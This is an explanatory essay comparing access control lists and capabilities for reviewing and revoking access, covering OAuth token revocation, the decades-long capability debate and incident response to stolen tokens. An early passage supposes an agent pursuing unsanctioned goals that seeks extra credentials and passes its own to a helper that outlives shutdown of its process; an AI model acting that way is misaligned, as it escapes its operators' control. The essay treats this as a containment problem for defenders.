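# Revocability or reviewability: which matters more for containing misbehaving agents

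## Two ways to contain an agent: listing who has access and cutting it off

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which people and programs may use which resources, such as files, databases, payment systems or other programs. Operators set the rules in advance, but a program may misuse access that the rules allowed, or a thief may steal its credentials. Containment means stopping further harm while such an incident is still going on.

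Two properties of a system help its operators contain a misbehaving agent. Reviewability is how easily and correctly they can list who can reach a resource, or what a given program can reach. Revocability is how quickly and completely they can withdraw access they have granted. System designers have argued since the 1970s about which of these a system should be good at. The argument matters again now that programs hold credentials for many systems and pass some of their access to other programs, which is called delegation.

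An agent is any program that acts on resources for somebody, from a nightly backup script to an AI model that picks its own next step. An agent's access can be misused in several ways, all of which count here as "misbehaving". A thief may have copied the agent's token and be using it from another machine, while the agent itself can still be working perfectly. The agent may have made a mistake, such as deleting the live database when its operator meant the test copy. Or it may be pursuing a goal that its operators never set, in which case it may look for more credentials or give its own to a helper. Killing the process ends a mistake, but it doesn't stop the thief and may not do much about an agent whose helper is already running elsewhere.

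### The access matrix

The usual picture of permissions is a table, the access matrix, which goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Each row is an agent, each column is a resource, and each cell holds the agent's rights over the resource. Here is one for a small company:

| | Customer records | Payment service | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read, write | none | none |
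| Billing agent | read | read, write | none |
| Coding agent | read | none | read, write |

Sandhu and Samarati explained in *Access Control* (1994) that a real organisation's matrix would be enormous and mostly blank, so almost all systems store slices of it rather than the whole.

An access control list (ACL) is a column that the system keeps with the resource. The ACL for the customer records has three entries, which let the support agent read and write, the billing agent read, and the coding agent read. A capability list is a row that stays with the agent. The billing agent's list has two entries, one for reading the customer records and one for reading and writing in the payment service.

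Each slice makes one question easy to answer. With ACLs, an operator can see who can reach the customer records by opening a single list. To see what the billing agent can reach, the operator has to check every resource's list for the agent's name, which is easy with three resources and tedious with fifty thousand. Capability lists make the second question easy and the first one hard.

Withdrawing access follows the same pattern, so ACLs and capabilities don't divide neatly into a reviewable design and a revocable one. Sandhu and Samarati point out that an operator can cut everybody off from a resource by replacing its ACL with an empty one, but has to visit every ACL to cut one user off from everything. In practice operators delete the user's account instead, which is fine for someone who leaves the organisation but clumsy for someone who only changes jobs. In the course slides *Access Matrix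 Model*, Sandhu (2021) rates ACLs as better per resource and capabilities as better per agent, for both review and revocation.

These difficulties come from where a system keeps its records, which can be changed. A database can hold the matrix as a table with one row for each right an agent has over a resource. The table works like a set of ACLs when sorted by resource and like a set of capability lists when sorted by agent.

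Even an accurate ACL can mislead an operator about who has access. An entry may name a group, in which case the operator also has to check the group's membership list. Some people may also have the right to edit the ACL and so to add themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder, in the part of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) titled *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, write that an ACL "apparently" answers the question of who may access something, because they have not yet dealt with who may modify it. The names are also usually coarse, so ten copies of an agent that share an account appear as one entry. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), observe that ACL systems in practice list accounts and not running programs, because programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep a list of them up to date.

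The matrix also does not record where each right came from. Suppose the operators gave the billing agent read access to the customer records, and the billing agent passed that access on to the coding agent. The coding agent's cell contains "read", just as it would if the operators had granted the access directly. If an operator then removes the billing agent from the ACL, the coding agent's entry remains, and nothing in the list indicates that it should be removed too.

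### Tokens that work like copyable keys

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket. Whoever presents it gets in, and the system does not look up a name.

The closest common counterpart on the web is the token used in OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user at another without the user's password. Revocation was one of the reasons for creating OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that users had been giving their passwords to outside applications and could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them.

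In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorization server that the site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a certain scope and duration of access. The printing service sends this token with each request for a photo. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service sends only to the authorization server, to get a new access token when the old one expires.

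Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard with the same main title, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without proving that they also hold a secret cryptographic key. In their sample response from an authorization server, the access token lasts one hour and comes with a refresh token. A thief who gets only that access token can use it for an hour at most, but one who gets the refresh token, and can pass for the client where the server checks, may have access for months. This is because a refresh token often works as a standing grant, which stays valid until someone withdraws it, whether or not anyone uses it.

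A bearer token behaves much like a door key that anyone can copy. Miller and colleagues describe a model of capabilities based on this analogy, in which people copy their keys for whomever they like, and they concede that nobody can revoke access in such a model. They deny that real capability systems work this way, which is a large part of the old dispute. Tokens are slightly less safe than the analogy suggests, because they can also leak without the holder choosing to share them.

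In one respect, though, a token is better than a brass key. Every copy is the same string, so if the authorization server cancels it, all the copies stop working, including any that nobody knew about. The drawback is that the legitimate agent loses its access along with the thief, because the server cannot distinguish between their copies.

How quickly the copies stop working depends on the token's design. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes tokens that are handles to a record at the authorization server. The resource has to check with the server each time such a token is presented, so a cancelled token fails at its next use. Other tokens contain the permissions themselves, so the resource can decide without contacting the server. Cancelling the refresh token then stops the supply of new access tokens, but the current one may keep working until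 it expires. If access tokens last an hour and an operator acts five minutes after the last refresh, the current token may work for another 55 minutes. ACLs can have a similar lag, since some systems let a running program keep using rights that it loaded before the list changed.

### What people mean by "review"

During an incident, reviewing access can mean finding out who can reach a resource, what an agent can reach, or what the agent did. ACLs have traditionally been good only for the first.

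Suppose a thief has the billing agent's token. The ACL on the customer records is of little use, because it correctly lists the billing agent. The operators want the agent's row of the matrix, which shows everything the thief could have accessed. If the system keeps only ACLs, they have to search every list to get that row, which is slow.

A list of permissions can't show what the thief actually touched. That requires an activity log, a record of what agents did with their access. Sandhu and Samarati treat auditing, the keeping and study of such records, as a separate service that access control has to work alongside. In his slides, Sandhu distinguishes the two with the questions "What are you allowed to do?" and "What did you do?"

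Sandhu and Samarati note that effective auditing requires good authentication, meaning that the system has correctly established who is making each request. If a thief uses the billing agent's bearer token, the log records the thief's requests under the agent's name, mixed with the agent's own. Investigators may be able to separate the two by network address or timing, if the log holds those details.

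### How much to revoke

"Revoke its access" is just as loose. In the small company it could mean any of these:

- Revoke the agent. The billing agent loses everything it holds, including the payment service, no matter who granted it.
- Revoke one grant. The billing agent loses the customer records and keeps the payment service.
- Revoke a grant and everything delegated from it. The billing agent loses the customer records, and so does the coding agent, which got its access from the billing agent. This is transitive revocation.

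*VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke access in workflows where AI agents from several organisations work together. It matches the type of revocation to the operator's goal. Revoking a whole agent makes sense when its key is stolen, since the thief has all of the agent's access, but it is a crude way to end a single delegation.

OAuth offers versions of these cuts, but they can leave some access in place. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that a server asked to cancel a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports cancelling access tokens. A server asked to cancel an access token may also cancel the refresh token, but doesn't have to. If an operator cancels only the access token, the agent can therefore use a refresh token that is still valid to get a new one moments later.

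Capability systems can revoke an agent's access, along with any access it has shared, by using a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the real resource. Miller and colleagues trace the idea to 1974. The operators give the billing agent a capability for the forwarder, not for the customer records themselves, so the billing agent can share only the forwarder with the coding agent. When the operators tell the forwarder to stop, both agents lose access to the records at once. The operators do not need to know that the coding agent exists. Being able to revoke access without reviewing who has it is the strongest argument for building a system this way.

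A system can also support both review and revocation by keeping better records. Gligor (1979), in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, proposed that a system maintain a graph of who copied which capability to whom. Operators can use the graph to see everyone who holds access and to trace the copies when they want to withdraw it. This approach hardly requires choosing between the two powers, since both depend on the same record, and a system that loses track of copies loses both.

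Whether operators should cut off everyone downstream depends on why they are revoking access. *Revocation postulates*, a paper on the logic of these choices, gives the case of a user who has abused her rights. It makes sense to delete the permissions she issued to others, because nobody trusts her any more. But if an agent has only moved to other work, the programs it set up may still need the permissions it gave them. The paper cites a classification by Hagström and colleagues that sorts revocation schemes by how far the withdrawal spreads to others, how it affects other grants that the same party holds, and how permanent it is.

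A transitive cut can remove too much access or too little. Suppose the support agent had separately given the coding agent the same read access to the customer records that it already had through the billing agent. If the operators cut off every agent downstream of the billing agent, the coding agent also loses the access it legitimately holds through the support agent, which is over-revocation. Forwarders would handle this case well, because the coding agent would hold two of them and lose only one.

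Under-revocation, which leaves access with someone who should lose it, is harder to see. *VERA* points out that operators administer revocation one domain at a time. An OAuth server can cancel the tokens it issued, but it cannot cancel one delegation across several organisations. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) also warns that cutting off all of an agent's descendants may not stop a message, reservation or prepared transaction that has already passed to a party outside the group. If the billing agent has queued a refund with the bank, cutting off the agent may not cancel the refund.

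### Stopping, finding the extent, repairing

In an incident, operators have to stop the harm, find out how far it went, and repair it. The power to list who has access and the power to cut it off are not equally useful for these tasks.

Stopping a misbehaving agent depends mostly on revocation. MITRE's *Credential Revocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, gives the purpose of revocation as preventing further malicious activity. Some review has to come first, because operators must know which credential or agent to cut off, but they can often do without a full list of who has access. In *Global Token Revocation*, a draft standard, Parecki (2026) proposes that a security tool send an authorization server only a user's identity. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again, so the tool does not have to find the tokens.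 However, revoking access tokens is optional under the draft, and the server's success reply means only that revocation has begun. A team that takes the reply as proof that access has ended may start repairs while the intruder still has access.

Operators use review to find the extent of the damage. The agent's row of the access matrix lists everything it could have touched, and the activity log shows what it did touch. The ACL is most useful when operators discover the damage before they know who caused it. If money is missing from the payment service, the service's ACL lists the accounts that could have been used to take it, either by their owners or by someone who may have stolen their tokens.

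Repair means restoring data, replacing credentials, and returning access to innocent agents that were cut off in the rush. To return that access, operators need a record of who should have it, and the more they over-revoked, the more they need that record.

### Three questions for every incident

To compare the powers across real cases, one can put the same questions to each:

1. What would a correct access list have changed?
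2. What would instant transitive revocation have changed?
3. What could neither have changed?

A correct list of who has access helps only when somebody reads it and acts. Its benefit is the access that a competent operator would have removed after seeing it before the incident, plus the time it would have saved during the response. The benefit of revocation is most naturally measured from the moment the operators first had reason to act. Harm done before then does not count towards that benefit, however fast the mechanism is.

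In the small company example, a thief copies the billing agent's access and refresh tokens at 9:00. By 9:20 the thief has downloaded the customer records, including one in which an employee wrote the password to the backup server. At 9:30 the thief sends a fraudulent refund through the payment service. An operator notices at 10:00.

A correct access list, read the week before, might have led the operator to ask why the billing agent could read every customer record. Narrowing that grant could have prevented most of the download, and quite possibly the loss of the password. Instant transitive revocation at 10:00 would have stopped a second refund. It would also have halted the coding agent, which had done nothing wrong but got its access from the billing agent. It would not have cut off access to the backup server, because the password is a downstream secret, meaning a credential found inside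 stolen data that opens another system. The password still works after the stolen tokens are revoked, so the operators would have to know about it and change it separately.

Neither listing who has access nor cutting it off at 10:00 would have prevented or reversed the refund. Any correct list would have included the billing agent's right to use the payment service, since issuing refunds is part of its work. Cutting off that access at 10:00 would not have recovered the money, which had already gone.

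## The dispute over capability systems, 1974 to 2015

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder credited ACLs with both revocability and reviewability, and found that a simple capability system had neither. They would therefore have disagreed that the choice is between ACLs for review and capabilities for revocation. The argument that capabilities are the revocable design depends on an extra component, which they already knew about and thought only partly useful.

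### Why a plain capability is hard to take back

Their example has two users, Doe and Smith. Doe owns a segment, a block of memory that works much like a file, and gives Smith a capability for it. Smith can't forge a capability, because the hardware marks every word in memory as either a capability or ordinary data. He can copy one, though, and store the copies wherever he likes. Doe then realises that the segment contains something confidential. He can't disable Smith's copies, because he doesn't know where they are. He can only destroy the segment, which also cuts off the users he still trusts.

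Smith may also have given copies to other people without asking or telling Doe, which is the problem of propagation. To list everyone who can reach the segment, somebody would have to search every segment in the system for copies of the capability. Even that would not be enough, because a user without a copy may hold a capability for another segment that contains one, or may reach one through a longer chain of segments. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the search would completely bypass the protection mechanisms.

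All of this follows from one fact. Copying a capability grants access, and a simple system neither asks anyone's permission nor writes anything down.

Designers had tried restricting the copying. One proposal put a bit in each capability that could forbid further copies. Another counted how many steps a capability had travelled from its source and stopped it after a fixed number; MIT's CTSS system used a version with a limit of two. Such restrictions make listing easier, but capabilities are useful largely because one program can hand another exactly the access it needs for a job, and the restrictions take away much of that ability. Saltzer and Schroeder left this as a research problem and, for the time being, advised designers to confine freely copyable capabilities to the lowest layer of a system and put something like an ACL on top.

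### Redell's indirect object

Redell (1974) had already given a partial answer in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, where he looked for a way to let programs pass capabilities on freely and still take them back later.

He first went through several methods that don't quite work. Suppose program A gives program B a capability for an object X and later wants to revoke it. A could keep control over B and search B's memory for copies, but B may be moving them around during the search, and some may have already gone to other programs. Or the system could give X a new identifier, which quickly makes every existing capability for X useless, but then every program that held one loses access, not just B.

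It works better if A keeps its capability and gives B a kind of pointer to it. This takes five steps:

1. A creates a link segment, a tiny piece of memory with room for one capability.
2. A turns a capability for the link segment into an "indirect" capability.
3. A copies its own capability for X into the link.
4. A reduces the rights in the link to what B should have, such as reading only.
5. A gives B the indirect capability.

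When B tries to read X, the system follows the link, finds the capability inside, and uses it for that one operation. B never receives the capability inside the link, so B can't keep a copy. B can copy the indirect capability and pass it to a program C, but C's requests also go through A's link. If A destroys the link, B and C both lose access at their next attempt.

B can also put a second link in front of A's before passing access on to C. If A's link allows reading and writing and B's allows only reading, C can only read, because the system grants only the rights that every link in the chain allows. Either A or B can then revoke C's access.

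One of Redell's goals was to let a distributor revoke some of the capabilities for an object and leave others alone, without knowing where all the copies had gone. The link achieves this because A never needs to know that C exists.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that indirect objects give "only slight help" with propagation and auditing, because the link contains a capability for X but no names. B can hand out as many copies of the indirect capability as it likes, and A can't tell whether one program or a thousand now depend on the link. If A makes a separate link for each program it deals with, it can list those programs, but not any others that receive copies from them.

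Redell wasn't satisfied with links either, because they would fill memory with tiny segments, the system would have to follow the chain of links at every use, and a badly made chain could trap the system in a loop. He proposed building revocation into the capabilities themselves by arranging them in a family tree, with each revocable copy as the child of the capability it came from. When a holder revokes a right from one capability, all of its descendants lose that right too.

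A program could still make an equal copy of a capability, for instance to move it from one place in memory to another. Anyone passing on a capability therefore has to choose between a child that they can revoke separately and an equal copy that they can't. Redell admits that this forces an early decision, and recommends passing on a child whenever there is any doubt about the recipient. He also accepts that revocation can't undo what the recipient has already done with the access.

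### What an ACL "apparently" answers

Saltzer and Schroeder put the ACL in what they call an access controller, a small object that stands between programs and the data. Programs hold pointers to the controller. Each time a program uses one, the memory system looks up the program's user in the ACL and checks whether the entry permits the operation. Smith can give anyone a copy of his pointer, but the copy is useless to anyone not on the list. When Doe deletes Smith's name, Smith's future attempts fail.

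Their "apparently" refers to the people who can edit the list, and finding all of them can take several steps. Early in the paper they ask whether a user named O'Hara could access file X in any way. Answering that means checking whether he is on the list, then whether he can edit it, then whether he can change who may edit it, and so on.

How many lists a reviewer has to check depends on the rules for editing an ACL. In one scheme, an entry in the ACL can include the right to change that same ACL. The reviewer can then see the editors on the list itself, but must remember that they can add anyone. In the other scheme, a higher list controls who can change each ACL, so that a department head can step in when someone is ill. The department head may not appear on the file's ACL but can quickly add himself, as can anyone above him, so a reviewer has to check every level of the hierarchy to find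 everyone who could do this. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that systems should put some check on this power, such as delaying each change by a day or requiring a second person to request the same change.

Revocation by ACL has a drawback too. Checking the list at every memory reference would be slow, so Saltzer and Schroeder suggest checking it once, when a program first uses a pointer, and copying the resulting permission into a hidden "shadow" register that later references use. If Doe then deletes Smith's name from the list, Smith's running program keeps its access unless the system clears every shadow register on every processor, which forces a fresh check at the next use. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a minor change to revocability, which is probably fair for a program that runs for a minute but less so for one that runs for weeks.

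They point out that the register holds a capability, and that Redell's indirect objects are closely related to the access controllers they themselves describe. In both designs, the owner keeps control of something that every request must pass through. Unlike Redell's indirect objects, access controllers contain the names of the people they let through, and much of the later argument is about this difference.

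The propagation graph that Gligor proposed in 1979 would supply the missing names. The system keeps the graph in memory spaces belonging to the programs that make the copies, but those programs can't access it. Separate operating-system processes update it as the system runs. Gligor presents this as a solution to both review and revocation in their most general form. But the system has to record every copy, and there may be a great many in a system built around passing capabilities from program to program.

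### The American guide of 1987

The US government favored ACLs. The Department of Defense had published criteria for rating the security of computer systems. Its National Computer Security Center then issued NCSC-TG-003, a guide for manufacturers to the criteria on discretionary access control, in which users decide who else may use their files.

Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, calls ACLs the most desirable way to implement discretionary access control. Her main complaint about capabilities is that holders can store them and pass them on without any control, so a system generally can't determine everyone who has access to an object, which also makes revocation very difficult. She refers readers to Redell for revocable capabilities. But the evaluation criteria already favoured ACLs, since their requirement for the top classes, B3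 and A1, was close to a definition of one: users had to be able to specify, for every object, which people and groups could use it and which could not.

Jordan acknowledges that ACLs have weaknesses. When an administrator changes a group's membership, the change affects an unknown set of ACLs. Even a correct ACL can fail to protect its file. In her example, a user (also named Doe) has a sensitive file whose ACL lets only him read it. A dishonest user, Drake, writes a useful utility and persuades Doe to run it. The utility runs with Doe's rights, so it can read the file and secretly copy the contents into another file that Drake can open, without violating either file's ACL. Jordan says capabilities could ideally have limited the utility to the files that Doe handed it.

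She writes in brackets that revocation "may not be an issue", because anyone who can read an object can copy it, and revoking access to the original doesn't affect the copy. But she adds that after revocation, the owner can change the original without the revoked users finding out.

So revocation protects what a file will contain later, which matters more if the file changes often. A thief who has copied last year's tax return loses nothing when the owner withdraws access, but one who has been reading a price list that changes every morning will soon have only old prices. Jordan's doubt also applies only to reading. A thief with access to a payment service has no copy to keep, and can make no more payments once that access is revoked.

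### The reply of 2003

By the early 2000s, researchers were stating as fact that capabilities couldn't be revoked. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that calls revocation "infeasible" in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references. Miller's group calls this belief the Irrevocability Myth and rebuts it with the forwarder.

In their version, the forwarder consists of two connected objects, F and R. To share a resource called Carol with Bob, Alice gives him F and keeps R. To end his access, she makes R drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has F, but it no longer gives him access to Carol. Miller and colleagues concede that the myth is true in the narrow sense that nobody has taken away Bob's capability.

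Miller and colleagues credit the method to Redell. He described a very similar mechanism, which he called a caretaker, but he had two objections to it. Calling an extra program at every access is slow, and Bob would hold a capability for a caretaker when he expected, say, a file, and might have to use it differently. In the systems that Miller and colleagues have in mind, programs reach everything by sending messages, so a general-purpose forwarder, F, can relay any message and Bob can treat it as if it were Carol. To save time, the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS store where a chain of forwarders leads, so they don't have to follow it at every access.

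Forwarders were known in 1974, yet the myth that capability systems couldn't revoke access persisted long afterwards. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* attributes this to the method of analysis. Earlier authors had claimed to prove the myth by studying only the access graph, which shows who holds a reference to what. On that graph, Bob's arrow to F looks the same before and after Alice revokes his access, because revocation changes how R behaves and the graph doesn't show behaviour.

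The 2003 paper also discusses propagation. In an ordinary capability system, Bob can pass F to Ted only if Bob already holds a capability for Ted. If no path leads from Bob to Ted, Ted can't have received F from him. This helps with review up to a point, because Alice can work out who could have received F, but not who did. None of the three myths in the paper is about listing the holders.

### Alice, Bob and Ted

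An example shows how the designs differ. Alice has a file of prices that changes every week. She gives Bob access to it, and Bob passes that access to Ted. Alice has separately given access to Dana, who should keep it. Then Alice stops trusting Bob and tries to revoke his access.

| Arrangement | Whom Alice can list | Who is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, and Bob adds Ted to it | Bob, Ted, Dana | Bob |
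| ACL, and Bob relays the data to Ted | Bob, Dana | Bob, and Ted with him |
| Copied key | Only those she gave a key herself | Nobody, or everybody if she changes the lock |
| Forwarder | Only those she gave a forwarder herself | Bob and Ted |

With a plain ACL, Bob can share his access only if he is allowed to edit the list or can persuade Alice to edit it. Ted's name then appears on the list, which is the best result in the table for review. But when Alice removes Bob from the list, Ted stays until she notices he doesn't belong there. If Bob also gave Ted the right to edit the list, Ted can put Bob back.

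Bob can also share the file without changing the list, by reading it each week and sending Ted the contents. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish these two ways of sharing. In a *de jure* transfer, a user gets the right to read the information. In a *de facto* transfer, he gets the information itself, usually as a copy and with someone's help, and may never get the right. Ted now has the prices but isn't on any list. Yet when Alice deletes Bob, Ted also stops getting new prices. In this case the ACL doesn't allow full review but does allow transitive revocation, the reverse of what the slogan implies.

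The copied key is the worst of the four. Alice remembers giving keys to Bob and Dana, but she can't know that Bob had one cut for Ted. Taking back Bob's key isn't enough, since he may have more copies. She has to change the lock, which shuts out Dana as well, and then give Dana a new key. Jordan describes the same problem with files protected by a shared password. To remove one user, the owner has to change the password, which locks out everyone who uses it, and send the new one to those who should stay.

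Alice gives Bob one forwarder and Dana another, and Bob shares his with Ted. If Alice stops Bob's forwarder, both men lose access and Dana is unaffected. But because Alice has never heard of Ted, she can't warn anyone about him, look into what he did, or cut him off while leaving Bob connected. Bob could cut off only Ted if he had made a second forwarder for him, but Alice would be relying on Bob to do it. Gligor's graph would let her both see Ted and cut him off, provided that Bob had passed him a capability. If Bob was only relaying the prices, she couldn't discover Ted through either a forwarder or the graph.

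### The argument about auditing in 2015

An exchange on a cryptography mailing list in February 2015 was mainly about whether it matters that Alice can't list Ted. One participant had explained that his servers check who is asking as well as whether they hold a capability, because he wanted to be able to tell a judge, if asked, that only Bob could have seen a photo. Williams (2015) agreed in *Do capabilities work?*, arguing that one can read an ACL from wherever the system stores it, but has to inspect the running system to understand who holds which capabilities.

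Williams put the point more strongly the next day. He wrote that ACLs can be audited, but that auditing capability tokens is impractical because it means examining the running state of entire systems. He accepted that a system could log each use of a token, but in his view a record of past uses doesn't reveal enough about what might happen next. In the example, if Ted had held the forwarder for a month without using it, he wouldn't appear in the log.

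"This isn't true at all," replied Arcieri (2015) in the same thread. He accused Williams of imagining a straw man with no way to confine or revoke capabilities, and told him to read the paper by Miller and colleagues. That paper supports Arcieri only in part. It shows that Alice can cut off people she can't list, and that she can rule out anyone Bob can't reach. But it gives her no list of who holds F, so if Bob can reach Ted, she would still have to look at the running system to find out whether Bob shared F with him, much as Williams said.

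Arcieri's criticism of ACLs was stronger. In a passage that Williams quotes, he describes tracing access from two directions, through the groups that a person belongs to and the groups that a resource admits. Groups contain other groups, and any path between the two ends lets the person in. He says this gets so hard to follow in complex systems that people invent logic languages to describe which connections a policy allows. Williams conceded the problem but pointed out that holders can pass capability tokens around, so somebody has to write rules about who may receive them, and those rules begin to resemble ACLs. Arcieri answered that whether tokens can be passed around "depends". Macaroons, which are tokens that can carry conditions on their use, can be tied to one encrypted connection so that they don't work for anyone else.

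A few days later in the same thread, Leichter (2015) described a policy that he thought capabilities handle badly: only people working in Area 51 may open file F. The staff changes, so the system has to decide when to check who works there. An ACL system usually checks when somebody tries to open the file. A capability system, as Leichter saw it, would have to grant or revoke a capability whenever someone joined or left.

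Laurie (2015) replied that this was a complicated way to do something simple. A capability system would normally use a "powerbox", code that holds all the capabilities and decides at each request whether to grant one. Leichter had already said that checking at request time would be pretty much equivalent to using ACLs. Laurie didn't dispute this, and answered that a policy somebody has defined as an ACL naturally looks like one.

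Leichter made two other points that have held up well. He admired the 2003 paper but said that it "cheats a bit", because it lets capability designers, but never ACL designers, add new parts to answer an objection. This seems fair. An ACL could record who added each entry, and when Alice deletes Bob it could also delete the people Bob had added, which would fix the first row of the table. He also pointed out that a full investigation has to establish whether a person had access at a particular time in the past. An ordinary ACL shows only who has access when it is read, which may be days after the theft. Leichter had never seen an ACL system that could check a past version of a group's membership, though plenty of databases can answer that kind of query.

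Elsewhere in the discussion, Frantz (2015) preferred to use the requester's identity only for the audit trail. He gave the example of a mother, late for a meeting, who asks a colleague to drive her daughter's car to the repair shop. A system that required the driver to be identified in advance would get in the way, and a good record of who took the car is often enough. That may be true among colleagues, but a record does less to stop someone who plans to steal the car.

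Neither side won the dispute. W3C CCG's *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-27* (2026), the minutes of a web standards group, records a call for more working examples of capability systems and mentions a new working group on "delegatable authorization for agents". One member, Joe Andrieu, thought a large obstacle was that programmers learn Linux-style permissions and ACLs first.

### How far the slogan holds

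Access control lists (ACLs) do make it easier to review direct access. A reviewer who reads the list and its group memberships, and checks who can edit the list, gets a good picture of who has direct access today. The review misses anyone who gets the data through a listed person.

The claim that capabilities can be revoked is true only of those issued through a forwarder or something similar. A plain capability is harder to withdraw than an ACL entry, as Doe discovered with Smith. ACLs also work well for removing one named person, but forwarders are better when that person has shared the access with others.

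A designer can combine ACLs with capabilities. Lopriore's *Access control lists in password capability environments* describes a system in which every object has an ACL whose entries name "domains", or bundles of rights, rather than people. A program enters a domain by presenting a gate, a kind of password that it can copy for other programs, optionally with fewer rights. The system supports revocation through both the ACLs and the gates. A reviewer can see from an object's ACL what each domain may do to it, but not which programs hold the gates. Frantz also pointed to two published ways of building ACLs out of capabilities, one in KeyKOS.

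Revocation through a forwarder requires advance preparation, while review of an ACL does not. An owner who has neglected an ACL for years can still read it during an incident, and it will be some use even if it is messy. A forwarder has to be there from the start. If Alice gave Bob a direct capability for the file in January, a forwarder she sets up in June does not affect the copies that he and Ted already have.

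## What responders are told to do when a token is stolen

When someone steals a token, official guidance and the big login providers generally tell responders to revoke it before they fully know who can access what. Responders first need some facts, mainly which token the thief has. The guidance also calls for reviewing permissions, but mostly before anything goes wrong.

The Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security goals from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this split. It puts the regular review of permissions under "Protect" and the containment of incidents under "Respond". NIST's current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), likewise treats Protect as part of preparation and Respond as part of the response itself.

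The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues doesn't give step-by-step instructions for dealing with a stolen token. They explain that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for NIST to keep them current in one document. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, most organisations finished responding within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Responders have to get specific steps from other sources, such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the companies that run login systems.

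### The usual order of steps

Taken together, the instructions give roughly this order:

| Step | Access list | Activity log | Revocation switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the credential | Helps | Needed | |
| Preserve evidence | Save a copy | Save a copy | |
| Revoke | Helps predict what will break | | Needed |
| Find what the thief accessed | Narrows the search | Needed | |
| Replace downstream secrets | Helps find what each secret opens | Needed | Needed in every system that a secret opens |
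| Notify | Fallback if the logs have gaps | Needed | |

Suppose the billing agent's operators notice a strange refund at 10:00. To revoke the token used, they need only the payment service's log, which shows which account sent the refund and, if the log is detailed enough, which token.

Before revoking a token, responders should save anything that revocation might destroy. Cancelling a token doesn't erase the payment service's logs, but deleting the agent's account might erase the record of what the agent could access and who approved that, so it is safer to disable the account. Killing the agent's process wipes its memory. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, published in 2020 by CISA and its partner agencies in four other countries, lists fixing a system before saving its data as a common mistake.

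The revocation step requires very little review. In emergency instructions for its login service, Entra ID, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. Administrators can do all of this without a list of the resources the user could reach, though such a list would help them predict what will break, especially if the "user" is a program that other programs depend on.

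In *Token tactics* (2022), Microsoft's incident response team recommends checking a compromised account straight after the token is revoked for mail-forwarding rules, newly enrolled devices and changes to its login methods. A thief can set these up in minutes, and they may keep working after the token stops.

Responders need the access list mostly when gaps in the activity log keep them from seeing what the thief read. An organisation that can't tell which customer records the thief opened may have to notify every customer whose record the token could access.

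Responders have to replace downstream secrets separately. CISA dealt with a large case of this in April 2024, after Russian state hackers stole emails between Microsoft and US government agencies. Some of the emails contained passwords and keys. CISA's emergency directive told agencies to act immediately on any credential they knew or suspected the hackers had. They did not have to finish reading the emails first. Agencies also had to reset credentials in connected applications, review login and token logs, and work out the full content of the stolen emails.

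### Whether to revoke before knowing the extent

The argument for revoking a stolen token at once is that a thief can do more damage the longer the token works. NIST's 2012 guide warned that delaying containment is dangerous because an attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. It added that an organisation might be liable if it knowingly let an intruder continue and the intruder then attacked somebody else.

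Responders may have reason to wait, because revoking only some of an intruder's access may achieve little and warn the intruder. CISA and its partners included pre-emptive credential resets in their 2020 list of mistakes. An intruder who has several credentials will switch to another or create new ones. The 2012 guide also described a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and may encrypt or overwrite the disk if responders disconnect the computer it runs on.

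CISA's 2021 playbooks for federal agencies partly reconcile the two. They list changing keys and revoking privileged access among the early containment measures. But agencies should find every route by which the intruder could return before they move on to eradication, which means removing the intruder altogether. Revoking one token may be enough for containment, but it doesn't show that the intruder is gone.

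Whether to revoke a stolen token immediately or search for other stolen credentials first depends on how much damage the thief could do in the meantime and what waiting is likely to gain. Suppose a thief is copying 1,000 customer records a minute and the search would take two hours. The thief would copy another 120,000 records in that time. Waiting makes sense only if revoking the token now would probably lead to something worse, for instance because the thief also controls an administrator's account and would use it to wipe the backups.

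Early revocation is therefore right for most thefts of a single token, especially if the service provider keeps the logs where the thief can't delete them. It is also right whenever the token can move money. The advice to wait fits cases where an intruder has been in the network for months, holds administrator rights and isn't doing much at the moment. In those cases, a few more hours of access add little harm, and responders can use the time to prepare to cut off every known route at once.

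Responders need review to cut off every route at once. Transitive revocation of one grant won't reach a credential that came from somewhere else, such as a password in a stolen document, and responders have to find that credential before they can revoke it.

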